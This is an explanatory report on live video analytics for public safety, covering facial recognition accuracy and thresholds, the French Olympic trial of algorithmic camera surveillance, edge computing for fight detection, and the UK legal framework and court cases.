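# Live video analytics for public safety on edge infrastructure: accuracy, privacy and reliability

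## How a live camera alert is produced

Live video analytics is software that analyses camera footage as it arrives and raises alerts within seconds. Police forces use it to look for wanted people in crowds, cities use it to count traffic, and other operators use it to watch for weapons or falls. Demand comes from having more cameras than staff can watch. *Edge Video Analytics* (Xu, Razavi and Zheng, 2022) cites a 2019 industry count of one surveillance camera for every eight people on the planet. Early programs relied on hand-designed image processing, which coped badly with changes in light, weather or camera angle. Deep learning, in which a program learns from many example images, made the detection of faces and objects far more dependable, but such changes can still cause errors. Engineers use the term data drift when scenes, light or people change so that live footage no longer resembles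 the footage used to train the model.

Much of the computing now runs at the edge, in the camera or on a machine near it rather than in a distant data centre. The most disputed use of live video analytics is live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera in real time with a watchlist, a set of reference images of people the operator wants to find. Police guidance and independent tests describe this use in more detail than any other, so this section follows a face through the system.

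### One man passes one camera

Before a live camera can pick out a man wanted by a court, the police must put his photograph on a watchlist. According to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), London's watchlist holds about 17,000 people and comes mainly from custody photographs, and CCTV stills are not accurate enough to use. The software turns each photograph into a face template, a list of numbers it can compare with other templates. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar templates. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the shared glossary of police in England and Wales, notes that templates work only with the algorithm that made them, so a force that changes its algorithm has to rebuild the whole watchlist from the original images.

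The man now enters the zone of recognition, the part of the camera's view where a face is large, sharp and well lit enough for the software to use. If he walks around it or looks down at his phone, the camera may not capture a usable image of him. Glare, rain or a hat can have the same effect. The operator also sets how many faces the software analyses in each frame, which matters when a crowd comes through.

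The software first detects the faces in each frame, whoever they belong to, and then works out which detections belong to the same person. Most cameras deliver 30 frames a second, so a man who takes four seconds to cross the zone appears in about 120 frames, and without tracking from frame to frame he could set off dozens of alerts. Corsight's Apollo 4 groups adjoining frames into one "appearance" and logs the highest-scoring match from it, according to *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. One walk can still become two appearances when another pedestrian briefly hides the man or when two cameras cover the zone, and the Laboratory's staff had to merge such duplicates before they could count anything.

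The software computes a template from the man's face and compares it with the templates on the watchlist. Each comparison gives a match score, which measures how similar the software finds the two face images. The score is not a probability of identity, so a score of 0.6 does not mean there is a 60 per cent chance that the man is the person on the list. Vendors choose their own scales. Some police deployments have run Corsight's software with a cut-off of 55, while the algorithm that London's Metropolitan Police uses, from the Japanese company NEC, has a default of 0.6, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*.

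That cut-off is the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. An alert tells a human that the system may have found its target, and here it pairs the street image with the watchlist image. *Live facial recognition*, the College of Policing's official guidance for forces in England and Wales, states that the software should immediately and automatically delete the man's template if no score is above the threshold.

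After an alert, an operator and an officer on the street compare the two pictures, allowing for bad light or a turned head. According to evidence published by the UK Parliament, the officer first decides whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to approach the person, and only then what action to take, if any. A false alert is an alert for a person or event that is not the target. The College of Policing distinguishes false alerts that staff recognise on the screen from "confirmed" false alerts, which are discovered only after an officer has engaged with the person. The difference matters to the person, who never learns of a false alert caught on the screen.

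### Two fractions and one threshold

The system can miss someone on the watchlist or flag someone who is not on it. Misses lower the true-positive identification rate (TPIR), which is the share of passes by people on the watchlist that produce the correct alert. False alerts raise the false-positive identification rate (FPIR), which is the share of passes by people not on the watchlist that produce an alert.

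TPIR = correct alerts for people on the watchlist ÷ all passes by people on the watchlist

FPIR = alerts for people not on the watchlist ÷ all passes by people not on the watchlist

Suppose 10,010 people each walk past the van once that afternoon, and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system raises a correct alert for nine of the ten and a false alert for two of the other 10,000. TPIR is 9/10, or 90 per cent, and FPIR is 2/10,000, or 0.02 per cent. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 9 of 11. The base rate is how common the target is among everyone and everything in the camera's view, here about one in a thousand.

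Published false alert rates do not always use the same denominator. The College of Policing divides false alerts by everyone who passes the camera, whether or not they are on the watchlist, while the National Physical Laboratory divides them by the number of passes by people who are not on it. The two rates hardly differ when ten people in a crowd of ten thousand are on the watchlist.

TPIR cannot be measured from an ordinary deployment, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked by without an alert. To measure it, police have to put known people, usually officers or staff, on a special test watchlist and send them through the zone, as the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* explains. The same guidance warns forces and vendors against aiming for the highest possible TPIR, since false alerts may rise with it.

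Raising the threshold can only remove alerts, because any score above a high threshold is also above a lower one. Some of the removed alerts are false and some are correct, while the number of people walking past stays the same, so both FPIR and TPIR fall.

The National Physical Laboratory measured how the alert threshold trades false alerts against missed matches. Its 401 volunteers made nearly 4,000 walks past police cameras in London and Cardiff, and its staff later ran the recordings through Corsight's software against a watchlist of 180,000 images. At a threshold of 45, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) was 93.8 per cent and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 1.20 per cent, or 48 false alerts. At 55, the TPIR was 89.3 per cent, with seven false alerts. At 63, there were no false alerts, but the TPIR fell to 83.1 per cent. Raising the threshold from 45 to 55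 therefore removed about six in seven of the false alerts and lost between four and five correct alerts per hundred passes. Raising it to 63 removed the last seven false alerts and lost another six correct alerts per hundred passes. Every setting produces some errors, and whoever chooses the threshold decides whether to have more false alerts or more missed matches.

### Live and retrospective searches

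The Metropolitan Police uses retrospective facial recognition after an event, when investigators have a picture of an unknown person, typically from CCTV, a mobile phone or a member of the public, and want to search for that face among custody images. The software returns a ranked list of candidates, and the user sets the list's maximum length and the minimum similarity for inclusion, as the National Physical Laboratory (2025) describes in a test of another product. A live system must return a single candidate while officers can still reach the person. Retrospective search is more common than live recognition in Britain. Every police force there routinely runs such searches on the Police National Database, according to evidence published by the UK Parliament.

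In a third kind of search, between these two, an officer photographs somebody with a phone and submits the picture on the spot. The Metropolitan Police calls this operator-initiated facial recognition and has set up a six-month trial with a small number of trained users. It is nearly as fast as a live search, but the College of Policing regards it as fundamentally different because a person decides to submit each image. A live system, by contrast, makes a template of every face it can detect in the zone, and nearly all of those faces belong to people whom nobody suspects of anything.

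Hong Kong's police use both live and retrospective facial recognition in one network. In RTHK's *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025), an officer said that for live use, investigators enter the features of a suspect or a high-risk missing person, and the system alerts them if any camera captures that face. For retrospective searches, police start with a known face and search stored footage for the places where it appeared, according to the press accounts gathered in *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026). London's retrospective searches work in the opposite direction. Hong Kong's force keeps facial recognition data for up to 180 days, according to The Star's *Hong Kong police to enable AI facial recognition on CCTV network* (2026), so it can reconstruct a person's movements months later. The British guidance on live use does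 not cover tracking a person from camera to camera.

### Identifying a person and detecting a thing

A system that looks for knives, falls or stopped cars starts with much the same steps as face recognition. *Real-time Video Analytics*, by Ananthanarayanan, Bahl and colleagues, describes a typical chain: a decoder unpacks the video, a detector finds the objects in it, and a tracker follows them from frame to frame. The detector labels each object with a class, such as "car" or "person", and the system then applies a rule instead of checking a watchlist. A rule might trigger an alert when a person has lain on a station platform for more than ten seconds. The software needs no reference photographs and cannot identify the person.

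Adapting the labels is easier than adapting the error rates. Cities told Ananthanarayanan and colleagues that they would like to detect double-parked cars but exclude those of first responders, and the label "car" does not distinguish between them. Behaviour is harder to define than an object, since somebody has to decide what counts as loitering or fighting before a program can learn it. An error rate per "pass" does not apply to falls, so an evaluator has to choose another unit, such as false alerts per camera per day.

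Number-plate reading detects an object, but the police can check the plate against a list, and a plate usually leads to a registered keeper. For privacy, it is therefore closer to face recognition than to traffic counting.

### Where the computing happens

The chain can run in any of four places, or be split among them: on a smart camera; on a small computer in a van, roadside cabinet or building, serving one or more cameras; on a control room's own servers; or in a cloud provider's distant data centre. Xu and colleagues, who admit that the field has no agreed definition of "edge", extend the term to an organisation's own server room if that is close to the cameras.

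The usual reasons for computing near the camera are delay, bandwidth and privacy. Sending footage to a data centre and back adds delay, sometimes a lot on a congested network. A pedestrian covers about seven metres in five seconds, so an officer beside the van can tolerate a short delay but hardly a long one. A system that controls traffic lights or warns a car needs a faster response. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues put one high-definition stream at 5 megabits a second and a 4K stream at 25, so a thousand high-definition cameras would send 5 gigabits a second, day and night, most of it showing nothing of interest. An edge computer can send only the alerts or the relevant clips.

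For privacy, what the operator keeps, and for how long, matters more than where the video is processed. Footage that never leaves the street cannot leak from a data centre, but an edge computer can still store faces. *Edge-Based Video Analytics* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists the security of many scattered and dissimilar machines among the field's unsolved problems.

Small machines also have less computing power, which is scarce even in large systems. Hong Kong's police have said that, because their computing resources are limited, they will run facial recognition only on particular cameras when they need it, according to reports collected in *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme*.

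### The present scale

British police mount the cameras on vans or lamp posts and put up signs to tell the public, according to the government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in London in the twelve months to September 2025, The Star reported. By then the force had raised its limit to ten deployments a week, according to Biometric Update's *London police can use live facial recognition 10 times a week*, and it announced more after that year's results, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Police in Western Australia, who are running an open trial with NEC's software, counted 900,000 scans in three months, a faster yearly pace than London's (McConvey, 2026, *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans*). Hong Kong's SmartView programme is larger. The Legislative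 Council's *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the "SmartView" programme* (2026) describes it as a "Government-led, territory-wide initiative" for public places with high crime and many pedestrians. At the end of 2025 the city had about 11,000 cameras, 5,000 installed by the police and 6,000 by other departments, according to RTHK's *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026). Facial recognition went live on the network on 16 November 2026, according to a police statement quoted by Zhao (2026) in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, an article in the state-run Global Times. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) gives the same date and also lists crowd monitoring and number-plate reading among the network's functions. The police plan to add 20,000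 cameras a year and reach about 60,000 by 2028, according to The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026).

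## Choosing what the cameras should detect

Operators can buy software that uses their existing cameras to detect almost any target, often several in one package. *City Sentinel* (Shabir, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that searches the same feeds for faces, number plates, fires, weapons, violence and road accidents. Some of these targets suit live detection far better than others. A target is more suitable if it is large and unobstructed in the picture, if two people watching the same clip would agree that it happened, and if somebody can act on the alert in time, but few targets meet all three conditions.

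### Faces and number plates

A watchlist face is the easiest target to define, because the passer-by either is or is not the person in the reference photograph, but poor images make it hard to match. In the National Physical Laboratory's street test, the software found about nine in ten people on the watchlist at a mid-range threshold. Shabir and colleagues' prototype matched 91.2 per cent of enrolled faces when the faces were frontal and well lit, about 75 per cent in dim light, and 52 per cent when a mask or something similar hid part of the face.

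A plate reader first finds the plate and then reads its characters. Speed blurs the characters, and an oblique angle squeezes them together. The same prototype had a reading accuracy of 85.7 per cent on test data, and it did worse when vehicles travelled faster than about 30 km/h or the viewing angle exceeded 30 degrees. Shabir and colleagues describe the figure as accuracy per character. If that is right and errors are independent, the software would read only about a third of seven-character plates without a mistake. The share would be higher if errors clustered on a few bad images. Shabir and colleagues consider the result good enough for logging but below the 95 per cent or more that automated enforcement usually needs. An operator can at least check the text against the photograph in a second or two, which is easier than comparing two photographs of a stranger.

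### The French Olympic trial

The fullest public record for the other targets comes from France. A law of May 2023 allowed real-time analysis of camera footage at sporting, recreational and cultural events with a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. It banned facial recognition and all other biometric processing, and no alert could by itself justify a decision about an individual. A decree then listed eight permitted events:

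- an abandoned object
- the presence or use of a weapon
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement, such as a sudden rush
- too many people in one place
- the start of a fire

Four operators took part: the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP and the city of Cannes. Between April and December 2024 they used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras at most, according to the official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025). During the Olympics it ran at 69 sites, all in the Paris region: 46 for RATP, 12 for the police and 11 for SNCF. Paris used software from Wintics, and Cannes used a product from Videtics. Neither product kept learning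 after installation. The interior ministry committed about €886,000 to the contracts.

Technicians calibrated each camera by drawing zones on its picture and setting limits, such as a number of people per square metre. An alert gave the camera, the time and the type of event. It did not mark the spot in the picture, so the operator had to find the cause. The main counts in the Comité d'évaluation's report are these:

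| Operator and period | Target | Alerts | False | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Forbidden area | 1,546 | 324 | 79% |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 41 | 88% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 22% |
| SNCF, six events | Forbidden area | 893 | 233 | 74% |
| SNCF, six events | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 | 33% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 42 | 90% |
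| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong way | 21 | 0 | 100% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 | 57% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | 100% |

The Paris police kept no such statistics during the Olympics, on the ground that their officers were not yet familiar enough with the tool.

### Forbidden areas and crowds

To detect an intrusion, the software has to find a person and check whether that person's position falls inside a drawn zone. It does not have to judge intentions. The most common error comes from perspective, because the head and chest of someone standing safely on a platform can appear over the track behind them in a flat image. Passengers stepping off trains, shadows and reflections also set off alerts. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing and canoeing site, insects, animals and branches moving in the wind did too.

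RATP considered only 11 of its 1,222 correct intrusion alerts operationally relevant, so a buyer who looks only at the 79 per cent figure will underestimate the work involved. The Comité d'évaluation therefore separates technical false positives, where the software is wrong, from operational ones, where it correctly detects something nobody needs to hear about, such as a maintenance worker on the track.

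Wrong-way detection uses the same elements plus a direction of travel. It worked well in Paris. During a marathon in Cannes, the direction was set backwards, and the supplier could not correct it before the race ended.

To measure density, the software counts people in a known area. A typical setting triggered an alert for more than ten people at more than five per square metre. People in a tight crowd hide one another, and cameras too close to the public do not show whole bodies. The precision looks high partly because operators chose limits that produced few alerts. None of the density alerts required an intervention, and the Comité d'évaluation suspects that staff on the spot would have noticed a dangerous crush anyway. When overcrowding became a real problem at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras set up to measure density had a view of it.

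A crowd movement is hard to define, since people leaving a concert also walk in the same direction at the same time. RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received no alerts during the Games, and SNCF recorded only two movements in the whole trial, so there are too few cases to estimate an error rate.

### Abandoned objects

Abandoned-object software flags an object that stays still with nobody beside it for a set time, such as a minute. The video does not show who owns a bag, so the software may flag one whose owner is standing just outside the picture, or miss one whose owner left while a stranger sat down next to it. The French systems could not tell one person from another, so they worked best when the space around the bag was empty, which is rare in a station.

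SNCF classified its 270 unattended-object alerts from the Olympics and found that 168 were false. Station furniture caused 94 of these, puddles, reflections and lighting caused 35, and the rest had other causes. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning or maintenance equipment, which left 21 useful alerts, or about one in thirteen of the total. The software also sometimes mistook seated or motionless people, including homeless people, for objects, which the Comité d'évaluation regards as a more serious error. Demand for this detection remains strong because SNCF has to set up a security cordon around some 14,000 unattended objects a year.

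### Falls, fires and weapons

Falls are hard to detect because they may last less than a second, and a person visible on the ground may have lain down on purpose. The Paris police tried fall detection during calibration and dropped it because the software confused people with any object of similar size. In Cannes, the software mistook the pavement for a person. Fire detection reacted to headlights, flashing emergency lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset. The Comité d'évaluation judges the performance of both fall and fire detection very unsatisfactory.

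Only Cannes tested weapon detection. A gun covers few pixels, a hand or coat hides most of it, and real cases are so rare that almost every alert is false. At the film festival in May, people set off alerts by stretching out an arm or scratching their nose, while the software missed some police pistols worn close to the body. By the Christmas market, lower cameras and better settings had improved detection. The software picked out the rifles of soldiers on patrol, but bag straps and pushchairs still caused false alerts. Police checked one weapon alert and found a blunt katana that somebody had won at the funfair.

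Shabir and colleagues report a mean average precision of 0.889 for knives and 0.846 for firearms. This score, from 0 to 1, measures how well a detector finds and outlines objects in labelled images. An operator cannot use it to predict how many times a day harmless objects, such as pushchairs, will trigger an alert. A false weapon alert can also do more harm than a false bag alert. At a US school, police handcuffed a pupil after software misidentified a crisp packet as a gun.

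The film festival shows how a poor choice of detection targets affects a control room. In 13 days, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms, about 168 per camera per day, or an average of one every thirty seconds across all cameras. Only one officer was on duty per shift. The officers handled 25,639 of the alarms, none of which required sending anyone out.

### What the alerts led to

The Paris police made one intervention because of the software, after an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne. SNCF made seven: three for intrusions during the Olympics, one for an abandoned object during the Paralympics, and three at earlier events. RATP passed 62 cases to its security control room over the whole trial, and a few led to a visit by staff. Dumortier (2026), a French human-rights lawyer, cites members of parliament and the evaluators for the view that the software did not contribute significantly to security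 at the Games.

The Games were a poor setting for judging the software's benefit, though, because police and volunteers were almost everywhere and the cameras seldom detected anything first. The software was most useful on a large uninhabited island at Vaires-sur-Marne, which had no permanent patrol and where officers on bicycles could respond to an alert. The Comité d'évaluation calls the operational value "limited but real".

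The larger gap in the French evidence is missed events. To count them, somebody has to watch the same footage independently or stage events in front of the cameras. The committee asked for sampling several times, but the operators rarely did it. SNCF compared its incident reports with the software's alerts and found no relevant incident that the software should have caught but didn't. At the committee's request, the police checked one day at Vaires-sur-Marne and confirmed that the only two patrols to enter the zone were the two the software had detected. The French counts therefore provide a good deal of evidence about precision but almost none about the share of events detected.

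### French law since the trial

The trial was due to end in March 2025. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, reviewed it that year and found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making it permanent or abandoning it. The government then included an article in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics to extend the trial by two years. *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) would have deleted that article, but it failed, and the trial was extended to 2027.

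Parliament has since extended the trial to 2030 through the "RIPOST" law of July 2026, most of which the Constitutional Council upheld on 14 August (RTL, *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"*, 2026). According to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that opposes the technology, the software may now also be used around buildings and public places that are permanently at particular risk. The interior minister will list these places. Authorisations for them can last three months, compared with the old limit of one month, and can be renewed for as long as the threat persists. The Senate's wording, which Ciotti, Allegret-Pilot and colleagues sought to restore in *Amendement n°847* (2026), would have allowed longer authorisations, lasting as long as the permit for the cameras.

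La Quadrature du Net expects near-permanent surveillance, and the renewal rule does not prevent it. Longer deployments would also give technicians more time to calibrate, removing one excuse for the thin results of 2024, when many events lasted only a few days. It is unclear whether anybody will measure the results of longer deployments, since the group did not know in September 2026 whether the evaluation committee would continue.

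### Fights, skeletons and language models

France's list does not include fights, although RATP staff asked for them. A fight has no fixed shape and the people in it block each other from view, so a detector has to analyse movement over several seconds. The violence detector that Shabir and colleagues tested classifies single frames, and is correct on 82.1 per cent of them. If it were wrong equally often on peaceful frames, it would wrongly flag about 15,000 frames a day from a camera sampled once a second.

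Two methods use more than one frame. In *From Skeletons to Semantics*, Sethupathy, Dumka and Schagen (2026) built both on the same edge computer, an Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor with 128 GB of memory.

The skeleton method reduces each person to 17 points, such as shoulders, elbows and knees, which removes the face but not all personal information. Once the tracker has 100 frames of a person, a second model estimates the positions in three dimensions, and a third assigns probabilities to 60 or 120 known actions. The system then produces a new result about once a second. It raises a danger alert when the probabilities of punching or slapping, kicking and pushing total more than 0.3. Actions such as falling and staggering trigger a lower-level warning at 0.5. The developers tuned these thresholds by trial on their demonstrator. The system also considers every possible pair of people in view, so a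 group of ten produces 45 pairs, each a possible source of error.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. This one receives four seconds of video at six frames a second, a sparser record of the preceding seconds, and a written instruction about what counts as dangerous. It can detect objects and surroundings that a skeleton lacks, and adding a new target requires writing a new sentence instead of collecting thousands of labelled examples.

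| Measured on the edge computer | Skeleton | Vision-language |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from event to result | 2.54 s | 5.49 s |
| Frames processed per second | 41.9 | 1.34 |
| Peak memory | 14.5 GB | 101.7 GB |
| Average graphics-chip power | 36.3 W | 20.1 W |

Nearly all of the skeleton delay comes from waiting for 100 frames, which takes 2.39 seconds at 41.9 frames a second. Cameras usually record 30 frames a second, so the delay on a live feed would be closer to 3.5 seconds. The power reading for the vision-language model may miss the bursts in which it does most of its computation, so it doesn't show that the larger model uses less electricity.

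Sethupathy and colleagues describe sources of false alarms but report no false-alarm rate. Shadows sometimes produced extra skeletons. When only the joints are shown, dancing can look like fighting, and a handshake can look like someone passing a stolen wallet. The benchmark had only nine videos, totaling less than eight minutes, which is too little to show how often either method would disturb an operator with false alarms.

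One proposed design combines skeleton analysis with a vision-language model. The skeleton analysis would run continuously, and the vision-language model would examine only the clips it flags. The part that would coordinate them has not yet been built. This arrangement would save computing and might filter out dancers mistaken for people fighting, but it could not recover a fight that the skeleton stage had missed.

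An operator who can write instructions for the detector may also be tempted to ask for "anomalies" or "aggressive behaviour". Other anomaly detectors learn the usual pattern of a scene and flag departures from it. Both approaches produce a mixture of alerts, because a street musician, a burst pipe and a man running for a bus are all unusual. French law ruled out such open-ended detection by requiring predetermined events, so the Olympic trial provides no figures for it. An evaluator cannot count misses until somebody lists the events that matter, and the operator may as well then specify those events directly. A vague target is safer for sorting recorded footage for review than for deciding whether to send officers.

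### Staged clips and a quiet street

Skeleton classifiers score above 90 per cent on the standard benchmark, in which volunteers perform set actions in front of a depth camera. Suppose a fight detector does even better. In a test on 500 ten-second clips of fights and 500 peaceful ones, it finds 95 per cent of the fights and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the peaceful clips. It therefore raises 475 correct alerts and five false ones, a precision of 99 per cent.

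The same detector might be used on a street with one fight a month. A camera records 8,640 ten-second clips a day, or 259,200 in thirty days. At the same error rates, the operator would receive about 2,600 false alerts in the month, or 86 a day, and probably one correct one. So few alerts would be correct because fights are much rarer on the street than in the test set, where they made up half the clips.

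To average one false alert a day, the detector could be wrong on only one peaceful clip in 8,640. A test with 500 peaceful clips is too small to confirm this, because a detector that made no errors on them could still have an error rate of 0.6 per cent, or about 50 false alerts a day. To measure the false alert rate, the operator needs weeks of uneventful footage from the actual cameras. To measure the miss rate, the operator needs events staged in front of the same cameras, because only about twelve real fights would occur in a year.

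Street footage also differs in kind from test clips. Before France awarded its contracts, the national testing laboratory tested five products on footage that the interior ministry had made for the purpose. The Comité d'évaluation found that results in service still varied with weather, light, crowding, furniture and distance from the camera. Technicians had done the calibration in fine weather, and operators had to switch some cameras off when heavy rain fell at the start of the Games.

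### A specification for people on railway tracks

Writing requirements forces an operator to make these choices explicit before anyone signs a contract. The example below is for a suburban railway with 20 fixed cameras on its platform ends and tracks. The limits are illustrative, and another operator would choose different ones.

The event to detect is a person staying for two seconds or longer inside the track zone drawn on the camera's picture while trains are running. A person sitting on the platform edge with their legs over the track counts. Passengers stepping on or off a train do not count, and neither does anyone standing behind the edge whose head appears over the rails in the picture. Staff working on the track count as detections, but the operator logs them separately. Further alerts from the same camera and zone within 30 seconds join the first one, a gap that RATP also used.

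The system may miss at most one entry in 20 by day and one in 10 at night. Staff test this with the line closed, entering from different points, in different clothing and in both wet and dry weather. If they make 59 entries by day, or 29 at night, without a miss, the railway can be about 95 per cent confident that the system meets the limit for that time of day. If the system misses an entry, staff check the recording to find out why and make more test entries.

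False alerts may not exceed 0.2 per camera per day, averaged over two weeks, and alerts of all kinds may not exceed one. RATP's experience suggests that the first limit is achievable. It had 324 false intrusion alerts over 20 days on 300 video streams, or about 0.05 per stream per day, though the rate per relevant camera was higher because not every stream ran intrusion detection. The second limit matters more for staffing. If 20 cameras each produce one alert a day and each check takes a minute, an operator spends 20 minutes a day on checks. At the alert rate of the Cannes festival, checking the alerts from the same 20 cameras would take 56 hours.

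An operator checks every alert within 15 seconds, on that camera and its neighbours. If a person is on the track, the operator first calls the traffic controller to stop or slow the trains, then sends the nearest patrol. SNCF left the software off at stations where no staff could arrive in time, but an alert is useful even when the patrol is ten minutes away if the controller can stop a train. If the operator sees authorised staff, they confirm the work with the controller and close the alert. If they see nobody on the track, they record the apparent cause, such as a shadow or a boarding passenger, so the technician knows which zone to redraw.

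## Obtaining legal authority and setting up oversight

An operator needs legal authority to switch the system on, even if the system meets its full specification. The operator must also justify the search, its targets, its location and its duration. No single Act of Parliament covers live facial recognition in England and Wales. Police rely on human rights law, data-protection law, equality law, official codes and two court judgments. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls this arrangement a "vast patchwork system". The government has promised a new law, but Parliament has not passed one.

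### What an operator has to show

The operator first needs a legal power to act. Police in England and Wales rely on general common law powers, which judges have recognised over the centuries. Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that finds and removes people with no right to be in the country, relies on "implied powers" from the Immigration Act 1971, according to its *IE LFR Legal Mandate*. The Act long predates the technology, so the argument depends on reading a general power to enforce immigration law as broad enough to cover scanning a crowd.

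Police need more than a legal power to use facial recognition, because a face template used to identify someone is sensitive data. Under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, police who lack a person's consent may process such data only where this is strictly necessary for law enforcement. To show necessity, an operator has to explain why a less intrusive method would not find the same people. The argument is fairly good at the Holyhead ferry port, where passengers arriving from Dublin face no routine passport control and an officer has few other ways to spot somebody returning in breach of a deportation order. It would be much weaker at a border checkpoint where officers or electronic gates already check every passenger's passport.

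Proportionality is a separate test that weighs the expected benefit against the intrusion on everyone scanned. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the Metropolitan Police's fixed cameras and the force made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). At Holyhead, two three-day trials in November 2025 scanned 7,512 faces and produced two alerts and one arrest, according to The Detail's *Dublin passengers scanned with controversial tech by UK border force*. Neither ratio alone determines whether a deployment is proportionate, because an arrest for rape justifies more intrusion than an arrest for a missed court date. But an authorising officer needs an estimate of the ratio to weigh the benefit against the intrusion.

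The operator records this reasoning in a data protection impact assessment, which describes what data the system collects, what could go wrong and how the operator will prevent it. An equality impact assessment examines the risk of unequal effects on different groups and how the operator will prevent them. The operator must complete both before deployment, so that it can still change the plan if the risks are too high.

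The next step is to set a rule for the watchlist. British Transport Police's *LFR policy* (2026) normally limits the list to people suspected of being near the deployment area who have already offended on the railway or used it to offend. The force left missing people off the list when its pilot began in February 2026 and said it would consider them later. The rule on offending is easy to check against records, but the rule on location is looser because it requires only "some possibility or likelihood" that a person will pass the cameras. Almost anyone in a large city might pass through a main station.

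The operator must also set the place and hours of the deployment and tell the public, usually with signs, leaflets and a notice published beforehand. A named officer then signs the authorisation. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) requires this officer to hold at least Grade 7, a senior civil-service rank, and to explain in writing why the deployment is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The officer must also consider the effect on local communities and confirm that staff have the right training. The officer works for the organisation that wants the deployment, and current English law does not require anyone outside it to agree.

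### Bridges v South Wales Police

Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner from Cardiff, brought the case that established most of these requirements. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition near him on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds.

On the first ground, the judges accepted that the police had the power to use the technology, but found that the force's policies gave officers too much discretion over who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. One watchlist category covered people about whom the police wanted intelligence, which could include almost anyone. On the second, the court found the data protection impact assessment deficient because it had not properly addressed the interference with private life. On the third, the force had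 breached its equality duty by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the force from checking.

Bridges lost on proportionality. The court considered the effect on him negligible because the system had deleted his data almost at once, and it refused to multiply that effect by the number of other people scanned. Much of the later argument is about this refusal. If small intrusions do not add up, scanning three million faces a year is little harder to justify than scanning three thousand. Campaigners answer that the scale itself is harmful, because people behave differently in a city where any camera might identify them.

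### Thompson and Carlo v Metropolitan Police

The second major case tested whether the revised policy that the Metropolitan Police adopted on 11 September 2024 took account of the first. The claimants were Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom officers had stopped after the software matched him to his brother, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026.

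According to the High Court's summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the claimants argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom they could use live facial recognition. They did not argue that the technology is unlawful in principle or that the police lack the power to use it. They said this discretion breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and Articles 10 and 11, which protect expression and assembly. Under all three articles, a rule that permits interference must be accessible and clear enough for people to foresee how the police will apply it, and must contain safeguards against arbitrary decisions.

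The policy allows deployments in three use cases. The first covers hotspots for crime or missing people, the second the protection of major events and critical sites, and the third applies when intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be at a particular place. The claimants concentrated on crime hotspots. According to William Page, a teaching fellow at Birmingham Law School, writing on the law blog Inforrm, the force lays a grid of hexagons over London and scores each one on three years of crime data. A hexagon is a hotspot if its crime rate is in the top 25 per cent for the local police command. Five categories of people, tied to types of offence or to court orders, can then go on the watchlist.

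The claimants pointed out how much of London the hotspots could cover. As Page describes it, the ranking is relative, so every command has hotspots however little crime it records. The judges considered that a broad power need not be arbitrary if clear rules govern its use, and that the rules on purpose, people and place were together sufficient. They also rejected the claim that police simply choose busy places. Some hotspots are quiet, and many busy streets do not qualify.

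The policy also lets the force draw on "operational experience" when it chooses hotspots, which the claimants thought would allow officers to follow hunches. The High Court read the phrase as the organisation's collective, evidence-based knowledge, used alongside crime data, and thought the public would expect police to use it. On protests, the judges relied on the duty to consider the "chilling effect", the risk that people stay away from lawful demonstrations for fear of being scanned.

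This reasoning answers only the claimants' challenge, which was narrow. They did not dispute proportionality, so the court never decided whether the force's deployments were necessary or struck a fair balance. They also brought no claim under the equality duty, which had helped Bridges to win. They suggested that police had used the same watchlist at two locations, because two lists were exactly the same size. The judges accepted that this might have happened, but it concerned how police applied the policy, not its contents. Inforrm reports that the judges also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, because they regarded the issue as speculative.

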